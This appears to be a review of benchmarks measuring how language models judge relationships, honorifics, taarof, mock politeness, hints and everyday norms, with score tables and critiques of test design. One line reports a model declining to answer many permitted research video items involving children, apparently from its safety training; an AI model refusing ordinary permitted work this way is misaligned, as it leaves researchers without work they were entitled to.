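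Annotators also disagreed about the kind of power involved. In a film about an abusive father, one annotator saw ordinary paternal authority and the other saw coercion. Where annotators saw power based on threats or rewards, models that disagreed with them most often chose a milder label, legitimate authority. This could matter when someone describes a controlling parent or boss and asks whether the behaviour is normal.

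Models scored low on religion in the Egyptian scenes because they inferred a character's religion from everyday phrases such as *inshallah* ("God willing"), while annotators often recorded that the scene gave too little evidence. Arabic speakers of different faiths use the phrase, so it is weak evidence of a speaker's religion.

The study is small, and the annotators had the advantage of watching the films. Atif and colleagues draw no conclusions about French or Egyptian culture. But the study shows that a model can correctly identify how two speakers are related and still misjudge the balance of power between them.

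### When models can also see and hear

A written dialogue leaves out voices, faces and ages, so a model might avoid some of these mistakes if it could watch the scene. Atif and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the video, but it produced usable answers for only 56% of the items. It often skipped scenes with children, probably because of its safety training. Two larger video tests provide clearer evidence.

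In *PIVOTS-Bench*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate relationships in 191 English-language videos on six five-point scales. The scales cover power, emotional involvement, how long-lasting the relationship is, whether it centres on a task, how pleasant it is and how cooperative it is. The three scales in SCRIPTS leave out the last two. The models rated each pair in both directions, because an employee may find the relationship colder than the boss does.

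On 121 clips from an existing video collection, GPT-5 matched the official rating 56.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.7%, while guessing would match 20%. GPT-5 had an advantage because the researchers used it to draft the official ratings, then changed about a quarter of them by hand. If it had repeated its drafts, it would have scored roughly 75%. Its ratings evidently change with the prompt and the evidence, and it had more evidence when drafting.

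Zhang and colleagues then used open Qwen3 models to measure how much different cues contribute. When the model had only the transcript, replacing words such as "father" and "boss" with neutral placeholders lowered its score by 2.5 points, so it did not depend entirely on those words. Adding the video to the full transcript raised the score by 3.1 points. Removing the sound lowered another Qwen3 model's score by 8.3 points on these clips, but by only 1.8 on a second set of more restrained conversations from YouTube.

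*SIV-Bench* (Kong, Zu and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,455 questions about 2,792 clips from TikTok and YouTube. Some questions are about visible details and others about feelings, intentions or what will happen next. For questions about relationships, the model chooses among 14 types, and models often did worst on these questions. They frequently mistook a boss and an employee for colleagues, and a coach and a player for teammates. GPT-4o had made the opposite mistake with the two Korean colleagues, so the evidence does not suggest that models generally see too much hierarchy or too little.

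Pictures also introduced misleading cues. A model could answer "teacher and student" because the picture showed a classroom, even when nothing the people were doing supported that answer. Models also mistook two friends in different sports uniforms for teammates, although different uniforms normally mean opposing teams.

Kong and colleagues tested people on 200 of the hardest questions, using the same clips the models were given. People answered 74.4% correctly, compared with 45.5% for Gemini 3 Pro and 39.0% for GPT-5.1. The researchers had picked questions that models tended to get wrong, which exaggerates the gap, and the questions were not limited to relationships.

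### Film dialogue and real conversation

Screenwriters have to show the audience quickly who everyone is, so a film character may call someone "my own brother" to his face, which real brothers have little need to do. Film speech also has fewer false starts and less small talk than ordinary conversation. Some SCRIPTS dialogues keep stage directions, such as a salute or a pause, which a pasted chat would not contain.

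A model may also recognize the film, even after the names are replaced. For example, the boy says "crazy, stupid, in love with her" about the girl, which is nearly the title of *Crazy, Stupid, Love*, one of the 28 American films. Kim and colleagues accept that scripts may not fully reflect real conversation, but defend them as a practical substitute because private conversations with reliable labels are hard to collect.

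Two other groups used Seamless Interaction, a large collection of recorded face-to-face conversations with information on how the participants know each other. *Who Are They to Each Other?* (Guan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 607 of these conversations. From the transcripts, GPT-5 mini correctly judged whether two people already knew each other 67.7% of the time. Among the pairs who did, it named the right relationship for 42.6%. It would have done better on both questions by always answering "they know each other" (72.7%) and "friends" (61.9%). It recognised only two of the 102 pairs of relatives. The newer GPT-5.4 was no more accurate.

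People found the transcripts hard too. In a sample of 50 conversations, individual readers named the right relationship for 29.6% of the pairs who knew each other, while GPT-5 mini did so for 48.7%. The readers also disagreed with each other a great deal.

These scores are much lower than those on SCRIPTS, but the two tests use different standards. SCRIPTS accepts any of several relationships that its annotators found plausible, while Guan and colleagues accept only the one on record. A high score on SCRIPTS therefore means that a model reads a scene much as the annotators did, but people can agree on how two real speakers are related and all be wrong.

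Girard, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *FriendBench*, made the topic of conversation nearly useless as a clue. They used 20-second clips of 96 pairs, half of them strangers, all discussing the same type of question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. From the transcript alone, people were right 49.9% of the time, and none of the nine text models did reliably better than chance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 52.1%. It mostly answered "strangers", so it correctly identified 90% of the strangers but only 15% of the pairs who knew each other.

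Sound helped both people and models. Individual listeners were right 56.3% of the time, and the best model, a version of Gemini Pro, scored 66.7%. When pictures were added, people improved to 60.9%, while the best model's score stayed at 66.7%. Girard and colleagues also took a majority vote of the viewers' answers, which scored 71.9%, but its lead over the model was small enough to be chance.

The poor results from text are partly due to the test's design, since friends normally reveal their relationship by mentioning people and events they both know. The recordings also come from a studio, with microphones clipped to the speakers. But a user who pastes a few lines from a chat may give an assistant just as little information. In that case, the assistant would help more by asking who the other person is than by guessing more accurately.

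## Testing pronouns, kinship terms and honorifics

After a model identifies how two people are related, it still has to choose words that fit the relationship. Bangla speakers make this choice whenever they say "you". A student in Dhaka serving tea at a family party would ask her professor *apni ki cha khaben?*, a classmate *tumi ki cha khabe?* and her little brother *tui ki cha khabi?* All three questions mean "Will you have tea?", and the verb ending changes with the pronoun. If she swapped the professor's question with her brother's, she would insult the professor and puzzle her brother.

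Calling an older person by name alone also often sounds disrespectful, so Bangladeshis use family words for people outside the family. A teenager might call an elderly stranger *chacha* (father's brother), and adults call acquaintances *bhai* (brother) or *apa* (elder sister). Some of these words depend on religion. Muslims call a father's sister *fupu*, while Hindus call her *pishi*.

### BanglaSocialBench

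Sijan and colleagues built BanglaSocialBench with six lifelong residents of Bangladesh, four Muslim and two Hindu. Of the benchmark's 1,719 items, 590 test pronouns. In one, a mother angrily asks her teenage son about his studies, and the model must say whether she would call him *apni*, *tumi* or *tui*. The writers varied the setting, the speakers' ages and genders, the tone and the purpose of the remark. Another 392 items ask for a kinship term or title, 345 are family-tree puzzles, and 392 ask about social customs, such as what to do when an employee gets a customer's bill wrong. Two annotators labelled each item, and the team discarded about 13% of the drafts as ambiguous or culturally weak.

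The puzzles, customs and kinship-word items offer four options with one right answer, so a model that guesses scores 25%. Pronoun items offer three options. The annotators accepted only one pronoun in 433 items, where a guess is right a third of the time, and two pronouns in the other 157, where it is right two thirds of the time. The chance score is therefore

(433/590 × 1/3) + (157/590 × 2/3) = 42.2%

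The published score for address terms combines pronouns, kinship terms and titles, and guessing would score about 35%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for all twelve models, which date from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Address terms | Kinship puzzles | Social customs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.2 | 92.5 | 86.4 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 67.8 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76.2 | 68.1 | 85.1 |
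| Claude Sonnet 4 | 75.5 | 89.0 | 86.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.4 | 48.1 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.0 | 49.9 | 77.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 64.8 | 64.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.8 | 48.7 | 77.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63.2 | 51.0 | 81.5 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 61.9 | 44.1 | 71.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0 | 42.6 | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.2 | 31.9 | 42.8 |

A model's accuracy on pronouns can differ greatly from its accuracy on kinship words and titles, but the combined score for address terms does not show this. Counts in the paper's statistical tests imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B both chose an acceptable pronoun about 85% of the time. For kinship words and titles, Gemini was right about 75% of the time and Gemma only 55%. Llama 3 8B got about 60% of the pronouns right but did no better than chance on kinship words and titles.

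The other two columns test social judgement less than their names suggest. In a typical puzzle, the model reads a list of several relatives and must work out what Rafiq is to Akash, which mostly tests logic. Some of the customs items have wrong options that few people would consider, such as telling a spouse in a crowded market that one's anger is "8 on a scale of 10". The pronoun items are more demanding, but they still explicitly prompt the model to say how one person would address the other, so it does not have to notice on its own that there is a choice to make.

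### Too formal more often than too familiar

When models chose a wrong pronoun, it was usually too polite. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often used *apni* where the annotators preferred *tumi* or *tui*, and errors in the other direction were rare for every family of models. Sijan and colleagues tested whether such a pattern could be due to chance using a binomial test, which assumes that each error is equally likely to be too formal or too familiar.

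Suppose a model makes 30 errors, 24 too formal and 6 too familiar. If each error were equally likely to be too formal or too familiar, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 0.14% of the time, so chance is a poor explanation. Most of the twelve models had an imbalance that was statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

A better comparison than a coin toss would be the errors that a model guessing at random would make on the same items. If *apni* is the only acceptable pronoun, every possible error is too familiar, and if *tui* is, every possible error is too formal, so the expected split depends on how many items of each kind the test contains. Since too-familiar errors were rare throughout, the lean towards formality would probably remain after this correction, but its size might change.

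The errors clustered in scenes where an elder speaks to someone younger and in informal settings. The speakers' relative age and the setting made a statistically significant difference for all twelve models, while the speakers' genders made none for any model. A habit of saying *apni* would produce this pattern, because *apni* is right when an assistant secretary speaks to a deputy secretary but wrong when an aunt speaks to her small niece. The annotators also agreed least about the best pronoun in everyday social encounters (0.64), so some of the models' errors there may be defensible. Accepting two pronouns for some items reduces this problem, although most of the models whose probabilities were available strongly favoured one pronoun even on those items.

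### Muslim kinship words for Hindu relatives

Sijan and colleagues also asked models what a person would call a particular relative, either stating the person's religion or indicating it through a name. Arnab Roy, for example, is a Hindu name, so he should call his father's sister *pishi*, but models sometimes answered *fupu*, the Muslim term. Models more often used Muslim terms in Hindu contexts than Hindu terms in Muslim contexts. The paper's main text and a chart both give this direction, though one table caption gives the opposite.

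The imbalance was significant for eleven of the twelve models. For DeepSeek V3.1, 51 of 56 such errors went the same way, and for GPT-4o, 42 of 47 did. The questions asked for Bangladeshi usage, and most Bangladeshis are Muslim, so the models may have used the majority's terms regardless of the name. A Hindu user asking for help with a letter to an aunt would then get one that addresses the aunt as if the family were Muslim.

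### Does the training text explain it?

Sijan and colleagues suggest that models are trained mostly on formal or translated Bangla, and on too little casual talk, speech from elders to younger people, and minority usage. This is a hypothesis, since they did not examine any model's training text or test whether different text would change the errors.

Javanese speakers choose among four levels of speech. Ngoko is the informal level for equals and people of lower status, and Krama is the formal level for superiors and strangers. Each has a more respectful version, Ngoko Alus and Krama Alus. In a sentence about a woman eating, the verb is *mangan* in Ngoko, *nedha* in Krama and *dhahar* in both respectful versions, which differ in the endings of other words. Farhansyah, Darmawan and colleagues (2025) tested seven models from 2024 on these levels in *Do Language Models Understand Honorific Systems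 in Javanese?*

In one task, the models received 160 situations with two speakers, such as a student and a teacher, and wrote one line for each speaker. A separate program trained to recognise the levels checked the lines. The models used the right level for 41% to 49% of the first speakers' lines and 55% to 60% of the second speakers'. They wrote mostly in Ngoko, so their typical mistake was to be too informal. Adding guidelines on when to use each level did not consistently help.

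Farhansyah and colleagues also blame the training text, because Ngoko dominates the available Javanese collections. If models simply defaulted to the safer, more formal option, they should have been too formal in Javanese as well, so the contrast with Bangla somewhat supports the training-text explanation. But the researchers measured public collections of Javanese and could not check what GPT-4o or Gemini was trained on.

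GPT-4o correctly labelled the speech level of 53.5% of 4,024 Javanese sentences, while a simple dictionary-lookup program was right on 88.4% of sentences from the same collection. Judging from the published figures, GPT-4o labelled about 1,650 sentences as Krama Alus, the most refined level, when only 601 were. Gemini 1.5 Pro also tended to overuse that label. Farhansyah and colleagues describe a general bias towards Ngoko, but for these two models that description fits the text they wrote better than the labels they assigned.

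Later stages of training probably matter too. In *Investigating the Automatic Translation of Korean Honorifics*, Cihlar, Bui and colleagues (2026) compared models tuned for translation with counterparts tuned to follow instructions. The translation models chose polite Korean forms more often than the instruction-tuned models did, and more often than human judges preferred. Models also tend to be formal in English, which doesn't require a choice between formal and informal pronouns. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) measured features such as long words, Latin-derived vocabulary and passive verbs, and found that models wrote fairly formally even when the prompt set no particular scene. A habit of formality could come from the assistant's general manner as well as from formal Bangla text.

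### Translating "you" from English

English "you" doesn't show rank, so a translator has to work out the relationship from other information. *Beyond "To whom it may concern"* (Merx, Vylomova and Cohn, 2026) gives the example of a sarcastic chat message between two friends, "I am glad that you agree". Without any background, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model translated it into French with the formal *vous*, which made the message stiff. When the prompt described the friends and the sarcasm, the model used *tu* and livelier phrasing.

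An AI judge scored how well the same model's translations suited their purpose, on a scale of 0 to 100. Stating the purpose and audience raised the average score by 16.5 points for conversation but only 2.5 for how-to texts. The judge always knew the intended audience, even when the translating model didn't, so low scores without instructions partly reflect missing information. Models can also use less direct clues. On existing tests of controlled translation, translations guided by a plain description of the situation were 96% as accurate as those guided by an explicit formality label.

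Models do not always default to formal language. Merx and colleagues found that models tend to address strangers online informally in German but with formal verb forms in Japanese, as speakers of each language often do. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, describes overly casual language and misplaced honorifics as common faults in Japanese output. Cihlar and colleagues found that language models became more casual in Korean once the addressee was identified.

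Scoring such choices is difficult because one email can mix several forms. Liu, Ishigaki and colleagues (2025), in *JaSocial*, assembled 1,200 Japanese emails, 200 for each of six relationships, including student to professor, employee to subordinate and student to friend. Their method compares a model's email with the typical mixture of honorific forms for the same relationship. An email from a student to a professor should rely mainly on humble forms, which lower the writer. This method suits whole emails better than a single right answer, but an email with the right mixture could still make the serious mistake of using a humble form for the professor's actions. The group's later paper, *Evaluating Social Intelligence in LLMs via Japanese Honorifics in Email Generation* (2026), reports that current models still miss cultural nuances.

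*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), by contrast, tests whether a model can choose a single verb form. The four wrong options mean the same as the right one and differ only in their level of respect, so a model cannot succeed just by knowing what the sentence means.

*LoCar* (2026), a test of in-car assistants, found that AI graders often confused two neighbouring Korean honorific forms, the polite styles *haeyo* and *hapsyo*. Their agreement with people was 0.69, and it rose to 0.94 when a simple program also checked the sentence endings. Researchers have little reason to leave this check to a language model when grammar marks the form so clearly.

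Hindi and Bangla speakers also have to choose between respectful and ordinary forms when they talk about someone who is absent. *Women, Infamous, and Exotic Beings* (Mukherjee, Mehta et al., 2025) studied these forms in 10,000 Wikipedia articles in the two languages and found that models' choices differed from Wikipedia's. This difference doesn't make the models wrong, because a model that copied Wikipedia would also give some groups less respect if Wikipedia's editors did.

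### Is too much formality a safe default?

There is a good argument for using the formal pronoun when unsure, because calling a classmate *apni* may only sound stiff, while calling a stranger's grandmother *tui* is an insult. An assistant that knows nothing about an adult user should say *apni*, as a human stranger would.

The argument is weaker when the assistant writes for someone else. If a mother asks for a message to her son and the model uses the formal *apni*, the boy may think she is angry or being sarcastic. Formality carries a message between people who are normally informal with each other, like the boss and assistant Hall and Hall describe. One of the cultural rules Sijan and colleagues used to write their customs items is that, between people who are close, "Distance is not good." Japanese speakers, too, use honorifics for more than politeness. *Beyond politeness* (Zhang and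 Chen, 2026) examines how users of a Japanese gay dating app choose between honorific and plain forms for effect in their self-introductions. Users lose that choice if a model writing for them always picks the polite form.

Even a mild pronoun error can do some harm when users rely on the model to translate into Bangla. They cannot correct the pronoun before sending the message, as a Bangla speaker could, and the recipient cannot tell that the cold tone came from the software.

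BanglaSocialBench counts every wrong pronoun equally. A model that uses *apni* for 30 friends scores the same as one that uses *tui* for 30 elderly strangers, although most people would much rather send the first model's messages. Researchers could ask native speakers how rude or cold each wrong form sounds in its scene and weight the errors accordingly. That would show whether a model's excess formality helps users avoid worse mistakes or only makes them sound distant.

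## Testing polite speech that is not meant literally

At the end of a taxi ride in Iran, the driver may say, "Be my guest this time." A foreign visitor might thank him and get out. An Iranian passenger would recognise the offer as *taarof*, or Persian ritual politeness, and insist on paying, as the driver expects.

Refusing is not always right, though. Gohari Sadr and colleagues describe two similar workplace scenes. In one, a boss gets up to pour himself coffee and asks an employee, "Do you want some coffee?" The employee should decline at first. In the other, an employee has brought everyone a traditional drink from their own culture and asks the CEO to try it, and declining could seem disrespectful. A model that has learned only that Iranians refuse offers will get the second scene wrong.

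Refusals can be ritual too. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) describes how a guest usually refuses food twice and accepts the third offer. A host who takes the first "no" literally may stop offering while the guest is still hungry.

### TaarofBench

TaarofBench, which Gohari Sadr and colleagues published in September 2025, consists of 450 role-plays. Each specifies the place, the user's and model's roles, some background and the user's remark. The model then writes the next line without seeing the expected behaviour. About 70% of the scenes call for *taarof* and 30% for a plain answer. In some *taarof* scenes, the model has to begin the ritual itself, for example by hesitating before asking for a favour. In others, it has to recognise a ritual offer or return a courtesy.

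According to the paper's appendix, the researchers wrote 150 scenes and had GPT-4 produce two variations on each. One variation changes a scene about a restaurant bill into one about popcorn at a cinema. The test therefore contains fewer distinct situations than its size suggests.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 with further training on Persian text. They also gave 30 of the scenes to three groups of 11 people, including heritage speakers, who are people of Iranian background living outside Iran who know Persian from their families. The table shows how often the replies met the expectation.

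| Group | *Taarof* expected | Plain answer expected |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, English prompts | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with the ritual. Llama 3 scored highest where *taarof* was expected (41.7%), and Dorna's extra Persian training gave it no advantage in these English-language scenes (40.7%). All five models did better with Persian prompts. The human percentages are rough because each group had only 11 people, but the three groups' scores are far apart. The models all date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

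The non-Iranians' mistakes show that taking a ritual literally can also make it seem hostile. In one scene, a guest has turned down chocolate several times and the host says, "I won't take no for an answer." The guest should now accept a piece out of respect. One non-Iranian participant instead answered, "Excuse me? I said no!"

*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) criticises TaarofBench for covering too little of Persian culture to measure whether a model fits that culture. The paper is right that a good score would not show that a model understands Iranian weddings or family law. But the narrow focus is useful for testing ritual politeness, because it let TaarofBench's researchers include many kinds of offer, compliment and request.

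### Why the two kinds of scene need separate scores

Suppose a test has 70 scenes that call for the ritual and 30 that call for a plain answer. The table shows how four invented models would score.

| Model's behaviour | Ritual scenes | Plain scenes | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always performs the ritual | 100% | 0% | 70% |
| Never performs it | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% |
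| Reads the cue correctly 60% of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The first three models do not respond to the cue, yet the one that always performs the ritual scores higher than the only model that does respond to it. If the test had 30 ritual scenes and 70 plain ones, the model that never performs the ritual would score highest instead.

A simple correction is to add the two scores and subtract 100. If a model performs the ritual in r% of scenes regardless of the cue, it scores r on the ritual scenes and 100 − r on the plain ones, so its corrected score is zero. The fourth model gets 20, and a perfect reader gets 100.

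On this measure, native speakers score 73 points on TaarofBench, heritage speakers 47 and non-Iranians 24. The five models' scores must be between 10 and 35. The models responded somewhat to the cues, but their high scores on plain scenes are due in large part to a tendency to answer plainly. The measure is only approximate here, because an attempt at the ritual can still fail.

Separate scores also help to catch errors in the totals. DeepSeek V3's published overall score is 56.2%, but it scored 36.6% on scenes where *taarof* was expected. With a 70/30 split between those scenes and the plain ones, even 93% on the plain scenes would bring its total to only 53.5%.

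DivanBench, a test by Sakhaeirad and colleagues, shows the opposite pattern. It covers 81 Persian customs, including *taarof* and many superstitions, and pairs a scene that follows each custom with one that breaks it. Some models approved both of standing up when elders arrive and of staying seated for comfort. Qwen2 7B accepted 84% of the correct scenes but rejected only 19% of the violations, for 3 points on the corrected measure. Llama 3.1 8B scored 36 points because it rejected 73% of the violations, though it accepted only 63% of the correct scenes and would rank below Qwen2 on those alone. All seven models in this comparison were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters.

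### Polite replies that break the rules

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also ran Llama 3's replies through Polite Guard, a program that classifies text by politeness. It rated 84.5% of the replies polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% met Persian expectations where *taarof* was called for. When a coworker offered to share lunch, for example, Llama 3 replied that it would love to try some and asked what there was. This was friendly but skipped the expected initial refusal. When a classmate praised its handwriting, it thanked them and described how hard it had been practising, where a Persian speaker would have played down the compliment.

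Polite Guard measures general politeness rather than *taarof*, so the gap is not a fault in the program, but developers cannot use general politeness ratings to check for *taarof*. The same problem arises in English. Experts who reviewed a model's politeness judgements for *T-FIX* (2025) found that it was reliable on words such as "please" and "thank you" but overrated phrases such as "I think" and "could you", which are not always polite in context.

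The models did best with gifts and worst with compliments and requests. Gohari Sadr and colleagues suggest that gifts are easier because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also calls for an initial refusal, so the pattern should be more common in the training text, but they did not examine that text. Models also differed by topic in ways that can't be seen in their total scores. DeepSeek V3 scored 64.3% on scenes about paying but struggled with requests, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did well on scenes about who sits or goes first (60.5%).

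To test the effect of gender, the researchers wrote 110 pairs of *taarof* scenes that differed only in whether a character was a man or a woman. All five models met the expectation more often when the user was a woman. GPT-4o did so in 43.6% of scenes with a woman and 30.9% with a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 46.4% and 32.7%. Some research suggests that Iranians use more *taarof* with women, so part of this difference could reflect real usage.

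The models' explanations suggest another cause. When a female friend offered to pay for dinner, GPT-4o insisted on paying because it was "customary in our culture for the man to cover the meal". The scene did not specify that GPT-4o was playing a man, and the rule about insisting on the bill applies to women too. A grader who checks only whether the model insisted would mark this reply correct. If the friend were a man, the same reasoning could lead the model to let him pay.

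### Chinese mock politeness

Unlike *taarof*, which uses insincere words to be kind, mock politeness uses kind words with an unkind intention. For example, someone might tell a friend who arrives late at a barbecue restaurant that it is a great honour for the place to receive such a busy man.

*The Mask of Civility* (Zhang, Xiang and Liu, 2026) tested how well six models could label 100 Chinese dialogues as polite, impolite or mock-polite. About 60 came from real sources such as television dramas and interviews, and a language model wrote the rest. With basic instructions, the models labelled between 72% and 86% correctly. DeepSeek V3.2 and ByteDance's Doubao Seed 1.6 tied for first, while GPT-5.1 scored 81%. When the researchers added definitions and examples, all six scored between 83% and 88%.

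Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese models outperform American ones, but they tested only one American model, and with basic instructions it beat both Alibaba models. The test had 100 dialogues, so a score of 85% could easily be off by seven points.

Moonshot's Kimi K2 sometimes mistook mock politeness for real politeness, apparently in 8 to 10 of the 100 dialogues. If a third of the dialogues were mock-polite, it misread more than a fifth of those, which readers could not tell from an overall score of about 80%.

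*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a much larger test, ZhenhuanBench, built from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese drama about rivalry among an emperor's consorts. In one scene, a consort congratulates a pregnant rival: "Sister Fucha is truly blessed, with child in just a handful of days." Everyone present knows that the emperor has hardly visited the rival, so the remark hints that the child is not his. The empress understands the insult, but another consort takes the remark as sincere praise.

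The 1,592 questions cover what the speaker intends, what a particular listener concludes, how everyone in the room reacts, and whether the remark is polite, impolite or mock-polite. The answers come from 47 hours of online commentary by one expert on the drama. The table shows four models' percentage scores on the 791 public questions.

| Model | Intention | One listener's conclusion | All listeners' reactions | Type of politeness | Overall |
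|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 59.4 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 50.4 | 39.0 | 63.2 | 49.3 |

GPT-5 was hardly better than GPT-4o overall, but GPT-6 Astra beat it by 21 points. The newest models usually recognise when a polite remark is an attack. They are worse at describing who in the room will notice, but that question requires a written answer graded by another model, so the percentages in the table are not directly comparable.

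Some of the improvement could come from knowledge of the drama, which fans have discussed at length online. When Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names on a subset of questions, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max fell from 67.9% to 58.2%. The dialogue and relationships stayed the same, so the model had apparently relied partly on the names. An assistant reading a message from a user's sister-in-law would not have this kind of background knowledge about her.

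### Hints

In *Read the Room, Read the Image*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels of indirectness. "Can you open the window?" is a conventional request, "I wish we had some fresh air" is a strong hint, and "The air feels stuffy" is a mild hint. Their test, READI, has 45 English and 57 Korean questions. Each question gives a model a picture of the scene and a remark, and the model chooses among four explanations of what the speaker wants.

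Eight models averaged 80% accuracy in English on conventional requests, 85% on strong hints and 45% on mild ones. In Korean they averaged 77%, 58% and 50%, so there they had trouble with strong hints as well as mild ones. These averages include several small models. Gemini 3 scored 93% in English and 88% in Korean, and GPT-5.2 scored 82% and 78%.

Those scores depend less on the pictures than you would expect from the test's design. When the researchers gave the models pictures from unrelated questions, Gemini 3 still scored 80% in English and 81% in Korean, so it could often work out the answer from the remark and the four options. The hardest English level seems to contain only about 15 questions.

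The way a test asks its questions can matter just as much. *NARU* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long Japanese videos. In one example, a host offers a guest another cup of coffee, which in some situations in Japan is a polite hint that the visit should end. On 148 multiple-choice questions about what speakers really meant, Gemini 3 Pro scored 64.2% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 57.4%, Flash's lowest score in any of the nine categories.

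Huang and colleagues then removed the answer options from a sample of 500 questions and had GPT-5.5 check how many facts from the official answer each reply contained. Here, both models scored highest on hidden meaning, at 93% and 88%. The multiple-choice version had deliberately plausible wrong options. The open version did not penalise extra claims, so a model could mention several interpretations and get credit for the right one, even though a user who wants to know whether to go home needs it to choose.

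Models also did well in other tests. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a study of implied meaning in Slovene, GPT-5 scored 81% with Slovene prompts and 83% with English ones, while people scored 85%. The largest gap was on remarks that deliberately give too little or too much information.

### Indirect refusals

People often refuse without saying no, and a language model grading replies can miss these refusals. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that models refusing a harmful request in English tended to begin with "I cannot". In Persian, they often explained first and refused later, or offered a legal alternative without ever stating the refusal. The grading model missed refusals unless they came at the beginning.

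*APRil* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) includes indirect refusals in a test of 2,196 Chinese scenes. In one scene, an account manager asks a colleague, Wang Lei, to introduce him to a client's technical director. Wang Lei usually answers at once, but this time he takes half a day. He says that the client has had many staff changes, and when asked again he sends a link to the client's public application form. He is probably refusing, although everything he wrote could be true.

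Each model does two separate tasks. It analyses the social cues, the people's mental states and the conflict between them, and it writes the next reply. Graders use a list of good points and errors for each scene:

score = 100 × (good points made − errors) / good points available

Scores below zero count as zero. Qwen3 4B took Wang Lei's explanation literally and scored 0 for its analysis. GPT-5.1 noticed the delay, recognized that he had avoided the request for an introduction, and scored 92. DeepSeek V4 Flash thanked him for the link but then asked him to put in a private word anyway. Its reply made one of the four good points and one error, so it scored 0. Gemini 3 Pro scored 100 for a reply that said it would use the form and ask around elsewhere, and offered to buy him a coffee.

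In another scene, Supervisor Liu thanks a data analyst for working overtime and says he will treat the analyst to dinner sometime. The offer may be only a courtesy, as in *taarof*, but here the best response is to accept the thanks warmly without suggesting a date or formally declining.

Four Chinese adults also completed both tasks for 110 of the scenes. The table compares their average scores with those of four models on the same scenes. In thinking mode, a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

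| | Social cues | Mental states | Conflict | Whole analysis | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking mode | 87.6 | 84.2 | 94.1 | 88.6 | 43.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.6 | 75.1 | 89.6 | 83.7 | 39.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.9 | 65.4 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 51.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 51.2 | 31.2 | 52.4 | 44.9 | 18.5 |
| People | 58.2 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 48.5 | 44.2 |

The stronger models' analyses scored much higher than people's, but points earned credit only if they were stated outright, and people seldom write down everything they have understood. The replies are a fairer comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the thinking version of Kimi K2.5 beat the human average on replies, and several other models came close. Mental states were the hardest part of the analysis for both people and these models, so the low scores on that part do not indicate a weakness specific to models.

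A model's analysis score is harder to compare with its reply score, because the list for replies contains almost twice as many possible errors for each good point. Replies also lose a point if they are longer than the scene. Without this rule, GPT-5.1 would have scored about nine points higher on the full set of scenes and ranked first.

Even so, some models interpreted a hint correctly and then replied badly. In one scene, a former roommate asks late at night whether it is worth quitting a job at 30 to study in Britain, and adds that he is asking for a friend. GPT-5.1's analysis scored 100 because it identified that he was probably talking about himself and did not want to say so. Its reply, which scored 0, teased him that the "friend" sounded like him and was nearly twice as long as the scene.

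## Testing knowledge of everyday norms within one country

Models get some of their best results when estimating how acceptable people find an ordinary act in an ordinary place. In the American study by Strimling and colleagues, GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than any participant's ratings were. This is the strongest evidence so far that models know everyday norms.

### The American ratings

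Strimling and colleagues combined 37 behaviours, from talking to belching, with 15 situations, from a bar to a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. In January 2023, 555 participants each rated 50 of these. For each scenario, the researchers then asked each model five times to estimate the average American rating, and averaged the answers.

They measured accuracy by mean absolute error, which is the average size of the gap between an estimate and the true value, ignoring its direction. If m is the model's estimate for a scenario, h is the human average and n is the number of scenarios, then

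mean absolute error = (|m₁ − h₁| + |m₂ − h₂| + … + |mₙ − hₙ|) / n

People rated reading in church at 6.43 and GPT-4.5 estimated 2.73, an error of 3.70. They rated running at a football game at 4.55 and the model estimated 7.77, an error of 3.22. The mean absolute error for these two scenarios is 3.46. If the errors kept their signs, −3.70 and +3.22 would nearly cancel out, and the model would look accurate.

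Across all 555 scenarios, GPT-4.5's mean absolute error was 0.68 on the scale from 0 to 9. Its error on reading in church was more than five times as large. A few large errors hardly affect the average. The ten scenarios with the largest errors account for about 8% of the model's total error, and without them its mean error would still be 0.64. A model with an excellent average score could therefore still give a user a badly wrong answer.

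The survey's averages had a typical standard error of 0.32, so even a model that predicted the true American averages exactly would miss the survey figures by about a quarter of a point.

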